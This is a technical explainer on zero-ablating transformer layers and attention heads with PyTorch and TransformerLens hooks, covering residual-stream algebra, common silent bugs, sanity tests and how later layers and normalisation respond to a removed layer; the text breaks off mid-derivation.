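# Zero-ablating transformer layers with runtime hooks: method, effects on the residual stream, and what the damage shows

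## The residual stream and what it means to remove a layer

In a zero-ablation experiment, the experimenter replaces the output of one component of a trained neural network with zeros, runs the network on the same inputs as before, and measures how its behaviour changes. In transformers, the design behind nearly all current large language models, the component is often a whole layer, one of the dozens of similar stages that make up the model. A hook, a function attached to the model while it runs, can make the replacement without changing the model's weights. What this removes from the model depends on how the layers connect to one another.

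### One token's path through the model

A decoder-only language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. An embedding table first maps each token to a vector, $x_0$, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer then adds another vector of the same length. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum of the embedding and these additions the residual stream. Each position has its own stream. The stream does no processing itself, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer's addition cancels it.

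A layer, or block, contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions using several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions' streams, and adds a projection of the result to the current stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. Before each sublayer, a normalisation step rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size for the sublayer to use.

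Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write such a block as two additions. With the layers numbered from 1 to $L$, and $x_{l-1}$ for the stream that enters layer $l$:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{l-1})), \qquad \hat{x}_l = x_{l-1} + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{x}_l)), \qquad x_l = \hat{x}_l + m_l$$

After the last layer, the model normalises $x_L$ once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

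Cross-entropy loss measures how well these probabilities predict real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over positions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats when the correct token has a probability of one half, and 10.8 nats for a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, which gives 2 and 50,000 in these two cases, and can be read as the number of equally likely candidates. Adding 0.1 nats to the loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.105, whatever the starting loss.

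### Why the sum makes removal well defined

Write $u_l = a_l + m_l$ for the update, the whole of what layer $l$ adds. Then $u_l = x_l - x_{l-1}$, and unrolling the additions gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l .$$

Zeroing a layer's update removes the layer exactly, because the update is one term in a sum. In older networks without skip connections, each layer's output replaces its input, $x_l = f_l(x_{l-1})$, so a zero output cuts off everything upstream. In a transformer, the next layer still receives the sum of the embedding and all the earlier updates. If every update is zeroed, only the embedding and unembedding remain. Elhage and colleagues analyse this "zero-layer" model, which cannot move information between positions, so the best it can do is approximate how often one token follows another.

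The residual stream passes around each layer with a coefficient of exactly one. *Transforming Rank* (2026) repeats an older argument for this choice. If every layer scaled the incoming stream by a constant $\lambda$, the path that bypasses all $L$ layers would scale the embedding by $\lambda^L$. For $\lambda = 0.9$ and 80 layers, that factor is about 0.0002, so the embedding would nearly vanish by the end. Because designers fix the coefficient at one, a layer with a zero update returns an exact copy of its input.

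Each update in the sum depends on the ones before it. Layer 6 computes its update from a stream that contains layer 5's update, so removing $u_5$ also changes $u_6$ and everything after it, and the final stream of the ablated model is not simply $x_L - u_5$. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, use the same additive structure to split a model's logits into contributions from separate heads and MLPs, and they caution that the split captures only what each component adds directly, not its influence on later layers. An ablation that runs the rest of the model forward captures both the direct contribution and the influence on later layers.

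All this holds for "pre-norm" models, which normalise the copy that goes into the sublayer. The original transformer was "post-norm", meaning that it normalised the stream itself after each addition. *Poolformer* (2025) describes pre-norm as now more common because it makes training more stable. In a post-norm model $x_l = \mathrm{Norm}(x_{l-1} + u_l)$, so the stream is no longer a plain sum of updates, and a zero update leaves $\mathrm{Norm}(x_{l-1})$ rather than $x_{l-1}$. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a post-norm chess network, therefore sets the sublayer outputs to zero but keeps the normalisation steps and their scale factors (though not their bias terms), so that the stream is still rescaled as it would be in the complete network.

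Another variant normalises both the input and the output of each module. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) gives its form as $y = x + \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Module}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$. The update is still added to $x$, but it is now the output of the second normalisation, so that is the vector to set to zero.

### Three operations under one name

"Zeroing a layer" can mean three things. Suppose the stream at some position enters a layer as $(3, 1)$ and the layer adds an update of $(-1, 2)$, so the intact model passes on $(2, 3)$.

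**Zeroing the update** gives $(3, 1)$, so the layer's output equals its input. Csordás and colleagues do this by copying the stream from before the layer to after it. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) calls this bypassing the layer, which removes the residual computation and preserves the skip path.

**Zeroing the stream** gives $(0, 0)$. This removes the embedding and every earlier update at that position along with the layer's own update, so the experimenter learns almost nothing about the layer. In a model without bias terms, zeroing the stream at all positions means that every later sublayer receives and returns zeros. The logits are then all zero, and the prediction is uniform over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss is 10.8 nats whichever layer is ablated. If every layer in a run gives a loss near that value,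 the experimenter has probably zeroed the wrong tensor.

Deliberately overwriting the stream can show up to which layer the model still uses a token's information. Csordás and colleagues do this by replacing the stream of a single token at a single layer with an average over many examples, which they call residual erasure. This method doesn't measure what any one layer contributes.

**Zeroing the weights** changes the model's parameters instead of its activations. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the attention and MLP matrices of one layer to zero, including biases, in Llama and Qwen models. A sublayer whose output matrix and output bias are zero returns zero, so for a whole pre-norm layer this has the same effect as zeroing the update. Nepal and colleagues write the ablated layer's output as $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x_{l-1})$,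 but by the block equations above it should be $x_{l-1}$, because the normalisation is inside the disabled branch. The error seems to be only in the notation, since a layer with these weights zeroed computes the identity however the paper writes it.

The equivalence breaks when only some of the weights are zeroed. If an attention head's query and key matrices and any biases they have are set to zero, the head gives equal weight to every position it can attend to, so it adds a plain average to the stream instead of adding nothing. Zeroed weights also affect every position and every generation step, and they have to be restored afterwards.

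From here on, zero-ablating a layer means zeroing its update, unless otherwise stated. The same operation works on a sublayer. Setting $a_l$ to zero while leaving the MLP active gives $x_l = x_{l-1} + m_l$, where $m_l$ differs from its value in the unablated model because the MLP's input no longer includes the attention output.

Zero-ablation differs from two related practices. In much of machine learning, an "ablation study" means building a system with and without some feature to show that the feature is useful. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes this after-the-fact justification of design choices from disabling parts of a trained model to learn about its internal structure. The other practice does the opposite of zero-ablation by keeping the update and deleting the skip path. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026)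 compares models built with one or both skip connections missing, and finds that its first result, a collapse in all of them, depended on the implementation. Such experiments test what a network needs in order to train, not what a trained network relies on.

### From lesions to layers

The term "ablation" and the reasoning behind it come from the study of brains. In the nineteenth century, Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and watched what the animals could no longer do, and Paul Broca traced a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* (Verma and Kumar, 2022) explains that if damage to an area abolishes a function, the area is necessary for that function (a single dissociation). If two patients with damage in different places lose different functions (a double dissociation), there is better reason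 to think the functions are separate. The paper also reports that Flourens could not make precise lesions. He found no specific deficits from small lesions, then removed large parts and concluded that cognitive functions are spread across the whole cerebrum, a conclusion influenced by the imprecision of his method.

*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* lists the causal link between damage and deficit as the main strength of lesion studies and their quasi-experimental design as a weakness, because a patient may have had undetected strokes or impairments before the lesion. Neural networks avoid this problem because the experimenter can choose exactly where to damage the model and can run the intact and ablated versions on the same input. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) explicitly borrowed the method from neuroscience and tested it on two image-recognition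 networks.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) reports deleting whole blocks from trained image classifiers with skip connections. Error rose smoothly with the number of blocks deleted, reaching about 0.2 when ten of the 54 were gone.

Early ablation work on transformers concerned single attention heads. Researchers had been plotting attention weights and treating them as explanations, until several studies showed that quite different weights could yield the same prediction. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the turn to ablation as a response to that problem. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros in a trained translation model. Removing a head changed the translation score significantly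 for only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the half of the model that processes the source sentence), and for four of those eight the score went up. When they removed many heads together, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of those in the language model BERT, before performance fell sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put a learnable gate on each of a translation model's 48 encoder heads and continued training with a penalty on open gates. On English–Russian translation, closing 38 of the gates lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations that runs from 0 to 100, by 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject, were the last to be removed.

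The two figures measure different things, though people often cite them together. Michel and colleagues left the remaining weights unchanged, so their result shows what the trained model depended on. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder, which let the surviving heads adapt. Their result shows what a model doesn't need after retraining.

Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream in these additive terms in 2021, tracing the design back to highway networks and residual image networks. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they left normalisation out of the equations. The additions work the same way in full-size pre-norm models, but normalisation cannot be ignored as easily, because its scale factor depends on the whole stream and so changes when any one update is removed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists averages, added noise and activations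 from another input as common alternatives to replacing a missing output with zero.

### What an experimenter hopes to learn

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) frames the basic question as whether a component is necessary for the observed behaviour. For a layer, this is usually a matter of degree, measured by how many nats the loss rises or how many points accuracy falls when the layer is removed. The damage may also depend on the task. Nepal and colleagues ran the same removals on mathematics problems and trivia questions to compare the two.

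Other experimenters remove a layer to find out which later layers use its output. Csordás and colleagues record the stream with and without layer $s$ and compute the relative change in each later layer's update. In a second version, they skip the layer only at earlier token positions and measure only at later ones, which separates the layer's effect on future tokens from its contribution to the current prediction. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same design to models trained on protein sequences. An engineer may only want to know whether the layer can be removed permanently to save computation.

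Damage is the change in a stated metric between the intact and the ablated model. Almost by definition, it shows whether the layer is necessary for that model's performance on that metric and those inputs. Further assumptions are needed to answer the most ambitious question, which is what the layer computes and whether an ability such as arithmetic is located there.

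## Attaching a hook that removes a layer while the model runs

Zero-ablating a layer with a hook takes about fifteen lines of code in PyTorch, the software library that most open language models use. It is easy to get wrong without noticing, because a hook that edits the wrong tensor (the array holding the activations) often runs without an error and gives a plausible result.

### When a hook runs and what it can change

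A PyTorch model is made of modules, which are objects that hold parameters. Each module has a `forward()` method, which computes an output from an input. In most implementations, each layer is a module that contains smaller modules for the attention sublayer, the MLP and the normalisation steps.

PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) describes two kinds of hook for the forward pass. A forward pre-hook runs just before `forward()` and can replace the module's input, while a forward hook runs just after it and can replace the output. The rest of the model then computes with the value the hook returned, or with the original value if the hook returned `None`.

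According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, users write a module's `forward()` method but evaluate the module by calling the object itself, as in `layer(x)`. That call runs the pre-hooks, then `forward()`, then the forward hooks. Calling `layer.forward(x)` directly skips that layer's hooks.

Hooks can only be attached to modules. The residual addition is usually a plus sign inside the layer's `forward()` method, so no hook can intercept the update $u_l$ as the layer adds it. The experimenter can instead edit the layer's output after the addition, or the two sublayer outputs before it.

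A forward hook receives the module, its inputs and its output. PyTorch always wraps the inputs in a tuple but passes the output exactly as the module returned it, so the experimenter has to know the output's type. According to the reference page for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the global version of the hook, only positional arguments are passed to the hook by default, and `with_kwargs=True` adds the keyword arguments. The Llama code in vLLM, an engine for serving language models, passes the attention module its input by keyword, so a pre-hook on that module receives an empty tuple in place of the input unless the experimenter sets this option.

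### The procedure in PyTorch

The experimenter registers a forward hook on the layer's module, runs the model, and then removes the hook. The listing below does this for a Llama or Qwen model from Hugging Face's Transformers library. In the listing, `ids` holds a batch of tokenised text.

```python
import torch

def skip_layer(module, args, output):
    x_in = args[0]                       # the stream entering the layer
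    if isinstance(output, tuple):        # some versions return a tuple
        return (x_in,) + output[1:]
    return x_in

model.eval()                             # switches off dropout
layer = model.model.layers[4]            # layer 5: Python counts from 0

with torch.no_grad():
    intact = model(ids, use_cache=False).logits
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(skip_layer)
    try:
        ablated = model(ids, use_cache=False).logits
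    finally:
        handle.remove()
```

The hook returns the layer's input instead of zeros because the module has already performed the residual additions, so its output is the whole stream $x_l$, not just the update $u_l$. Registering the hook returns a handle, whose `remove()` method detaches the hook. The `finally` clause calls this method even if the run fails. The damage is the loss computed from `ablated` minus the loss computed from `intact`.

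A second method puts one hook on the attention module and one on the MLP, and each returns zeros. The MLP still runs on a stream that lacks the attention update, but the second hook discards its output, so the layer outputs $x_{l-1}$ unchanged. An experimenter needs this method to remove only one sublayer. In the Llama code, the attention module returns a pair, the attention output and the attention weights, and the hook should replace only the output.

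Neither version saves any computation. The layer does all its usual work and the hook throws the result away.

### The same experiment in TransformerLens

TransformerLens is a library for studying the internals of language models. It works around the plus-sign problem by placing identity modules, which return their input unchanged, at named points inside the model. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* calls them hook points. An experimenter refers to one by a name such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, the stream after block 5, and the functions attached there run on PyTorch's ordinary forward hooks. Two of these points hold the vectors that the attention sublayer and the MLP add to the stream, so here the hook can return zeros:

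```python
def zero(update, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(update)

hooks = [("blocks.4.hook_attn_out", zero),
         ("blocks.4.hook_mlp_out", zero)]

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=hooks):
    ablated = model(ids)
```

The context manager removes the hooks when the `with` block ends, even if an error occurs. For a single forward pass, `model.run_with_hooks(ids, fwd_hooks=hooks)` attaches and removes them in the same way.

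The names in this listing belong to `HookedTransformer`, which the documentation now labels legacy. The current default, `TransformerBridge`, has its own names, such as `blocks.5.hook_out` for the output of block 5. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` makes the older names work too.

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a trade-off between such tools. The version of TransformerLens that Dumas discusses reimplements each architecture, which gives uniform names but can introduce small numerical differences from the original model. NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code and so keeps its inconsistent names, such as `model.transformer.h` for the layers in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. Dumas's library, nnterp, adds uniform names on top of NNsight. An experimenter can skip layer 4 in nnterp by assigning `layers_input[4]` to `layers_output[4]`, and the library detects whether the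 module returns a tensor or a tuple.

### Zeroing the weights or deleting the layer instead

Zeroing the weights of a whole pre-norm layer gives the same logits as the hook, but if the program crashes before the experimenter restores the original weights, the model in memory stays damaged. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) remove attention heads this way in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They save the original weights, zero the slices of the query and output projections that belong to a head, and restore the originals after each series of ablations.

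Edited weights have the advantage over hooks that they are saved with the model. PyTorch's state dictionary contains a model's parameters and buffers but not its hooks, so an experimenter who saves it while a hook is active and loads it elsewhere gets the intact model back. Anyone who wants to share an ablated model has to edit the weights or delete the layer.

Deleting the layer's module from the list of layers is the only one of these methods that makes the model smaller and faster, so it suits pruning. It also renumbers every later layer. After layer 5 is deleted, the old layer 6 becomes layer 5, so a loop that deletes layers by index will remove the wrong ones unless it accounts for the shift. A hook leaves the numbering unchanged, and removing the hook restores the model exactly. It is also the only one of these methods that can act on some tokens and not others.

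### Choosing the layer, position and step at run time

PyTorch calls the hook function on every forward pass, so the experimenter can change what the hook does between passes by changing the variables it reads. In the next listing, `state["layer"]` selects the target layer, and `state["mask"]` is a tensor of shape (batch, positions, 1) that is true wherever the hook should remove the update.

```python
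state = {"layer": 4, "mask": mask}

def make_hook(index):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        if state["layer"] != index:
            return None                  # leave this layer as it is
        is_tuple = isinstance(output, tuple)
        y = output[0] if is_tuple else output
        y = torch.where(state["mask"], args[0], y)
        return (y,) + output[1:] if is_tuple else y
    return hook
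```

The experimenter registers `make_hook(i)` on every layer `i` once, keeps all the handles, and runs a layer sweep by changing one number.

Positions are harder to track when the model generates text. The model first processes the whole prompt in a single forward pass, called prefill, and then runs one pass for each new token, called decoding. Each attention sublayer caches the key and value vectors it computed for earlier positions, so later passes don't have to recompute them. The hook therefore receives every prompt position at once during prefill but only one position at each decoding step. An index of 7 selects the eighth prompt token during prefill and causes an error during decoding. An index of −1 works in every pass, but it selects a different token each time.

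To make a hook act at a fixed position or step, the experimenter has to maintain a counter. Some code detects prefill by checking whether the input has more than one position, but this fails for one-token prompts and for engines that process a long prompt in several pieces. In batches where shorter prompts are padded on the left, the same index also refers to different prompt positions in different rows.

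### Three ways to remove one layer's contribution

Zhang and colleagues show what this control is good for. They want to know which later layers depend on a given layer $s$, mainly in Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with eight billion parameters, as it works through school mathematics problems. For each later layer $l$ they compare its update in the normal run, $u_l$, with its update under the intervention, $\tilde{u}_l$:

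$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert u_l - \tilde{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

The value is 0 if layer $l$ computed exactly what it would have computed without the ablation, and 1 if the change was as large as the original update.

**Ablation throughout.** The hook from the first listing stays on for the whole run and skips layer $s$ at every position, in the prompt and in every decoding step, so $x_s = x_{s-1}$. $D(s,l)$ then captures every route from $s$ to $l, including routes through the layers between them. If the ablated model picks its own tokens, the two runs soon contain different text, and $D$ mixes the effect of the missing layer with the effect of different words. Feeding both runs the same tokens avoids this.

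**Ablation during prompt processing only.** The experimenter attaches the hook, runs the prompt with the cache switched on, removes the hook and continues decoding from the stored cache. Any change in later steps must then come from removing layer $s$'s output at the prompt positions. The ablated model still produces the first new token, because that token comes from the last position of the prefill pass. The hook discards layer $s$'s output only after the layer's attention has run and stored its keys and values as usual. When layer $s$ is restored during decoding, it can therefore read the prompt from its own cache exactly as in the intact model. Only the layers above it have caches computed from the altered stream.

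**Subtraction from a single later layer's input.** Zhang and colleagues first run the model normally and record $u_s$. They then take the stream that enters layer $l$, subtract $u_s$ from it and recompute only layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_{l-1} = x_{l-1} - u_s$$

A forward pre-hook on layer $l$ can subtract $u_s$, the update from an earlier layer $s$, from layer $l$'s input. The layers between $s$ and $l$ keep the updates they computed while $u_s$ was present, so the measurement isolates layer $s$'s direct effect on layer $l$. Layer $l$'s skip path carries the altered input forward, so every later layer also lacks $u_s$, and the experimenter should disregard the rest of that forward pass. To continue the pass with $u_s$ removed only from layer $l$'s input, a second hook has to add $u_s$ back to layer $l$'s output.

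Zhang and colleagues repeat the subtraction for generated tokens only, to find out whether the model reuses the contribution later. According to their main text, they subtract only at the generated positions, but according to the appendix, they make the same subtraction as before and restrict only the measurement to those positions. These are different experiments because subtracting $u_s$ at the prompt positions changes what the generated positions receive through layer $l$'s attention.

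Removing middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances in all these settings. But the values of $D$ are not comparable across settings because they are averaged differently. According to the appendix, whole-layer ablation averages each update over positions before taking the norm, so opposite changes at two positions can cancel. The subtraction experiments compute the ratio at each position and then average.

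### Removing a single attention head

To remove one attention head, the hook has to go inside the attention sublayer. Write $z_h$ for the output of head $h$, a vector of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The output projection turns the heads' outputs into one vector of 768 numbers:

$$a = \sum_h z_h W_h + b$$

Here $W_h$ is head $h$'s block of the projection matrix, and $b$ is a bias. Every head can contribute to all 768 numbers. Setting $z_h$ to zero removes only head $h$'s contribution.

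Each head in GPT-2 small can contribute to all 768 numbers of $a$, so zeroing the first 64 doesn't remove the first head, even though each layer has twelve heads and $12 \times 64 = 768$. Suppose there are two heads, each with a single output number, which the output projection turns into a contribution of $(1, 3)$ from head 1 and $(4, -2)$ from head 2. The sublayer's output is their sum, $(5, 1)$. Removing head 1 leaves $(4, -2)$. Zeroing the first number of the output instead leaves $(0, 1)$, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

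Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing ablation codebase and measured its effect. The naive version zeroed a slice of the attention module's output with a forward hook, while the corrected version zeroed the same slice of the output projection's input with a forward pre-hook. Huang ran both on each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the task was to predict the fourth. Huang measured damage as the average fall in that word's log-probability over 100 examples.

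The two sets of 144 damage values were almost uncorrelated (Pearson 0.057, Spearman 0.110). The five most important heads under the naive method included none of the top five under the corrected method. Two lists of five drawn at random from 144 heads would share none about 84% of the time, so the naive hook did no better than chance at finding the heads that mattered. The two methods' values differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. This is about a sixth of the 0.412 nats that the corrected method's top five heads averaged on held-out examples, though Huang calls the two figures comparable. The correlations and the lack of overlap are better evidence that the methods disagree.

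Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller model in the same family with 72 heads, and got a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap in the top five. Other architectures may give different correlations. The algebra applies to any attention sublayer whose output projection mixes its heads. In TransformerLens, the right place for the hook is `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`, which holds the heads' outputs before the projection, with a separate dimension for the head number.

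Ablating a whole attention sublayer avoids the problem, because a hook that zeroes all 768 outputs removes every head completely. Zeroing the module's output also removes the bias $b$, whereas zeroing all twelve heads before the projection leaves $b$ in the residual stream.

### Errors that raise no exception

Returning zeros from a hook on the whole layer is the most damaging mistake in layer ablation, because it erases the residual stream. In a model without biases, the predictions become uniform, which makes the mistake easy to notice. In GPT-2, the later layers have biases, so the predictions look less obviously broken. But every position carries the same vector regardless of the text, so the logits are identical at every position and for every prompt. Comparing the logits at two positions will reveal the error.

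Library updates cause other errors. Dumas reports that since version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers have returned a tensor instead of a tuple, and that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. For example, when `output` is a tuple, `output[0]` is the stream for the whole batch, and the line `output[0][:, -1] = 0` zeroes the last position of every sequence. When `output` is a tensor, `output[0]` is the first sequence in the batch, and the same line zeroes the stream's last coordinate at every position of that sequence. The code still runs, and the measured damage is small. Printing the damage for each sequence separately reveals the problem, because only the first sequence changes.

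Serving engines may arrange the layer differently. In vLLM's Llama code, a layer returns two tensors, the MLP output $m_l$ and the residual stream $\hat{x}_l$ before that output is added. The next layer's normalisation step adds the two. A hook that zeroes the first returned tensor therefore removes only the MLP's update, whereas on a Hugging Face layer that returns a tuple it would erase the stream. To skip the whole layer, the hook has to return a pair that sums to $x_{l-1}$. It can return the pair that entered the layer, except at the first layer, where the second tensor doesn't exist yet. Copying that pair in a pre-hook is safest, because a fused operation may overwrite its inputs. The arguments are also in a different order. The first one is the list of token positions, so `args[0]` in the listings above would pick up the wrong tensor.

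A hook that stays attached after its run also alters every later run. In a layer sweep, the second measurement then lacks two layers and the third lacks three, so the damage tends to increase as the sweep proceeds. Running the sweep backwards reverses the trend across layers, whereas a real difference between layers would remain. Notebooks make this error likely, since running a cell twice attaches a second hook and overwrites the handle of the first. A duplicate skip hook on the same layer has no further effect, but a duplicate hook that subtracts a vector subtracts it again. In TransformerLens, hooks added outside its context manager or `run_with_hooks` stay until the user calls `remove_all_hook_fns()`, and hooks marked as permanent survive that call unless the user passes `including_permanent=True`.

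Compiled models can skip a hook. `torch.compile` translates a model's Python code into faster, optimised code, and Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, says that it used to drop hooks silently. It now includes forward hooks that the user registers before compiling and doesn't change afterwards. By default it does not check for later changes, so a hook added after compilation may never run, and the measured damage is then exactly zero at every layer. A hook removed after compilation may keep running, in which case the baseline doesn't return to its old value. Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` makes the compiler check for changes and recompile, but the model runs somewhat slower. For most ablation work it is simpler not to compile. In the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a user marks the hook with `torch._dynamo.disable`, which keeps the hook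 in ordinary Python while the rest of the model compiles. This helps with hooks the compiler cannot translate, but the user should still attach them before compiling.

Fused code has a similar effect on a smaller scale. When one optimised operation replaces several modules, the hooks on those modules never run. Dumas notes that accessing attention probabilities requires the slower "eager" version of attention and does not work with Flash Attention, which is fused.

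The key-value cache can carry results from one condition into another. If the experimenter processes a prompt with the intact model, attaches the hook and continues from the same cache, the later layers still read keys and values from the intact run. The ablation then covers only the new tokens, so the damage will often look too small. Reusing a cache from an ablated run contaminates the intact baseline. To check a run with the layer ablated throughout, the experimenter can score the same tokens in one pass without a cache, then step by step with a cache. The logits should agree up to rounding.

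### Tests to run first

Before any of these tests, the experimenter should run the intact model twice on the same input and check that the logits match exactly. If they don't, the model may still be in training mode, in which dropout randomly zeroes some activations, or the hardware may be adding numbers in a varying order. If the hardware is the cause, the difference between the two runs sets the tolerance for every later comparison.

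A no-op hook, which returns the layer's output unchanged, should give the same logits as no hook. If the logits differ, the hook is returning the wrong type or shape, or its presence has switched the model to a different code path. The hook should also count its calls, because a hook that never runs also leaves the logits unchanged.

After `handle.remove()`, the logits should exactly equal those from before the hook was attached. Huang tests this before running the experiment, and also tests that the pre-hook zeroes only the chosen head's part of the projection input. Repeating the restoration test at the end of a sweep catches hooks that were left attached.

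With the skip hook on layer $l$, the stream that enters layer $l+1$ should be identical to the stream that entered layer $l$. The experimenter can record both with pre-hooks. A second forward hook on layer $l$ is a less reliable way to record the output, because hooks run in the order they were registered, and one registered before the skip hook receives the original output. For the last layer, the pre-hook goes on the final normalisation step. If the skip hook has a position mask, the streams should match at the masked positions, and the other positions should keep their usual output. A masked hook also allows a second check in a decoder-only model, where removing the update at position $t$ must leave the logits at all earlier positions unchanged.

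Dumas builds similar checks into nnterp. Whenever a model loads, they test the shapes of module outputs, whether interventions change the result, and whether skipping a layer preserves causality. The checks detected the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day of its release. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that they can miss subtle errors in identifying modules. One way to look for such errors is to zero the layer's output weights and biases in a copy of the model and compare its logits with the hooked model's, since the two methods share almost no code.

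## What zero-ablation does to the residual stream

Skipping layer $k$ changes the final stream by more than the missing vector, because every later layer now works from a different input.

### The direct effect and the downstream response

Let a prime mark values from the ablated run. The layers before $k$ run before the hook acts, so their updates stay the same. The hook sets layer $k$'s update to zero, and each later layer adds some new update $u_l'$. The final stream is then

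$$x_L' = x_0 + \sum_{l<k} u_l + \sum_{l>k} u_l' .$$

Subtracting the intact sum, $x_L = x_0 + \sum_l u_l$, and rearranging gives

$$x_L' = x_L - u_k + \sum_{l>k} \left(u_l' - u_l\right).$$

The first term, $-u_k$, is the direct effect of the ablation, which reaches the output without passing through later layers. The sum is the downstream response, the total change in what later layers add. The equation holds at each token position separately. If the hook removes the update only at early positions, the direct effect is zero at later positions, and any change there must come through the attention sublayers of later layers.

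The stream is a sum, but the later layers' response to removing $u_k$ is not a simple function of $u_k$. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point about vectors that an experimenter adds to the stream, and it applies equally to removing one. The MLPs' activation functions and the normalisation steps are non-linear, and attention brings in information from other positions, so the only way to find the response is to run the rest of the model.

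A layer sweep runs the rest of the model after each ablation, so it measures only the total effect, which combines the loss of the layer's direct contribution with any changes in later layers. Suppose that removing a layer lowers the correct token's logit by 0.3, ignoring normalisation. The sweep would record the same damage in at least three cases. The layer may have contributed 0.3 itself, while the later layers' contributions stayed the same. It may instead have contributed 1.0, and the later layers compensated for 0.7 of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this kind of compensation, in which a later attention layer increased its own contribution after an earlier one was ablated. Or the layer may have contributed nothing to that logit directly, and the later layers that used its output together contributed 0.3 less.

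The number of later updates that can change also depends on which layer is removed. In an 80-layer model, removing layer 1 can change the updates of all 79 layers after it. No layers follow layer 80, so the damage from removing it comes entirely from the loss of its own update.

Separating the two parts takes little extra work. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compute a component's direct effect by subtracting its output from the final stream of an intact run and applying the final normalisation and the unembedding again. If $f$ stands for those last two steps, the total change in the logits splits into

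$$f(x_L') - f(x_L) = \left[f(x_L - u_k) - f(x_L)\right] + \left[f(x_L') - f(x_L - u_k)\right].$$

The first bracket is the direct part, and one intact run is enough to compute it for every layer. The second bracket is the effect of the response, and computing it also requires the ablated run. Because $f$ is not linear, applying the response before removing $u_k$ would split the total somewhat differently.

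The balance between a layer's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers can vary greatly within one model. Csordás and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed the updates made by later layers, but it affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Most of the effect that these second-half layers have on the output is therefore probably direct.

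### Normalisation rescales what the layer never touched

The final normalisation can change a logit even when the removed update had no component in the direction that the logit reads. RMSNorm, the version that Llama and many other recent models use, divides each entry of the stream by the root mean square of all $d$ entries and multiplies it by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

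The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, the older version, also subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned bias at the end.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the final normalisation has gains of 1 and a negligible $\epsilon$. The last layer adds $(0, 4)$, and everything else in the stream sums to $(3, 0)$. In the intact model, the final stream is $(3, 4)$, its root mean square is 3.54, and the normalised vector is $(0.85, 1.13)$. Without the last layer, the stream is $(3, 0)$, its root mean square is 2.12, and the normalised vector is $(1.41, 0)$. A logit equal to the first coordinate of the normalised vector therefore rises from 0.85 to 1.41, an increase of two thirds, although the layer added nothing to that coordinate.

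Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the general formula. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the factors by which the final normalisation divides the stream before and after the ablation, and let $d_k$ be the removed component's own contribution to a logit, calculated with the original factor $S$. For a zero-ablated component with no layers after it, their formula becomes

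$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\, d_k .$$

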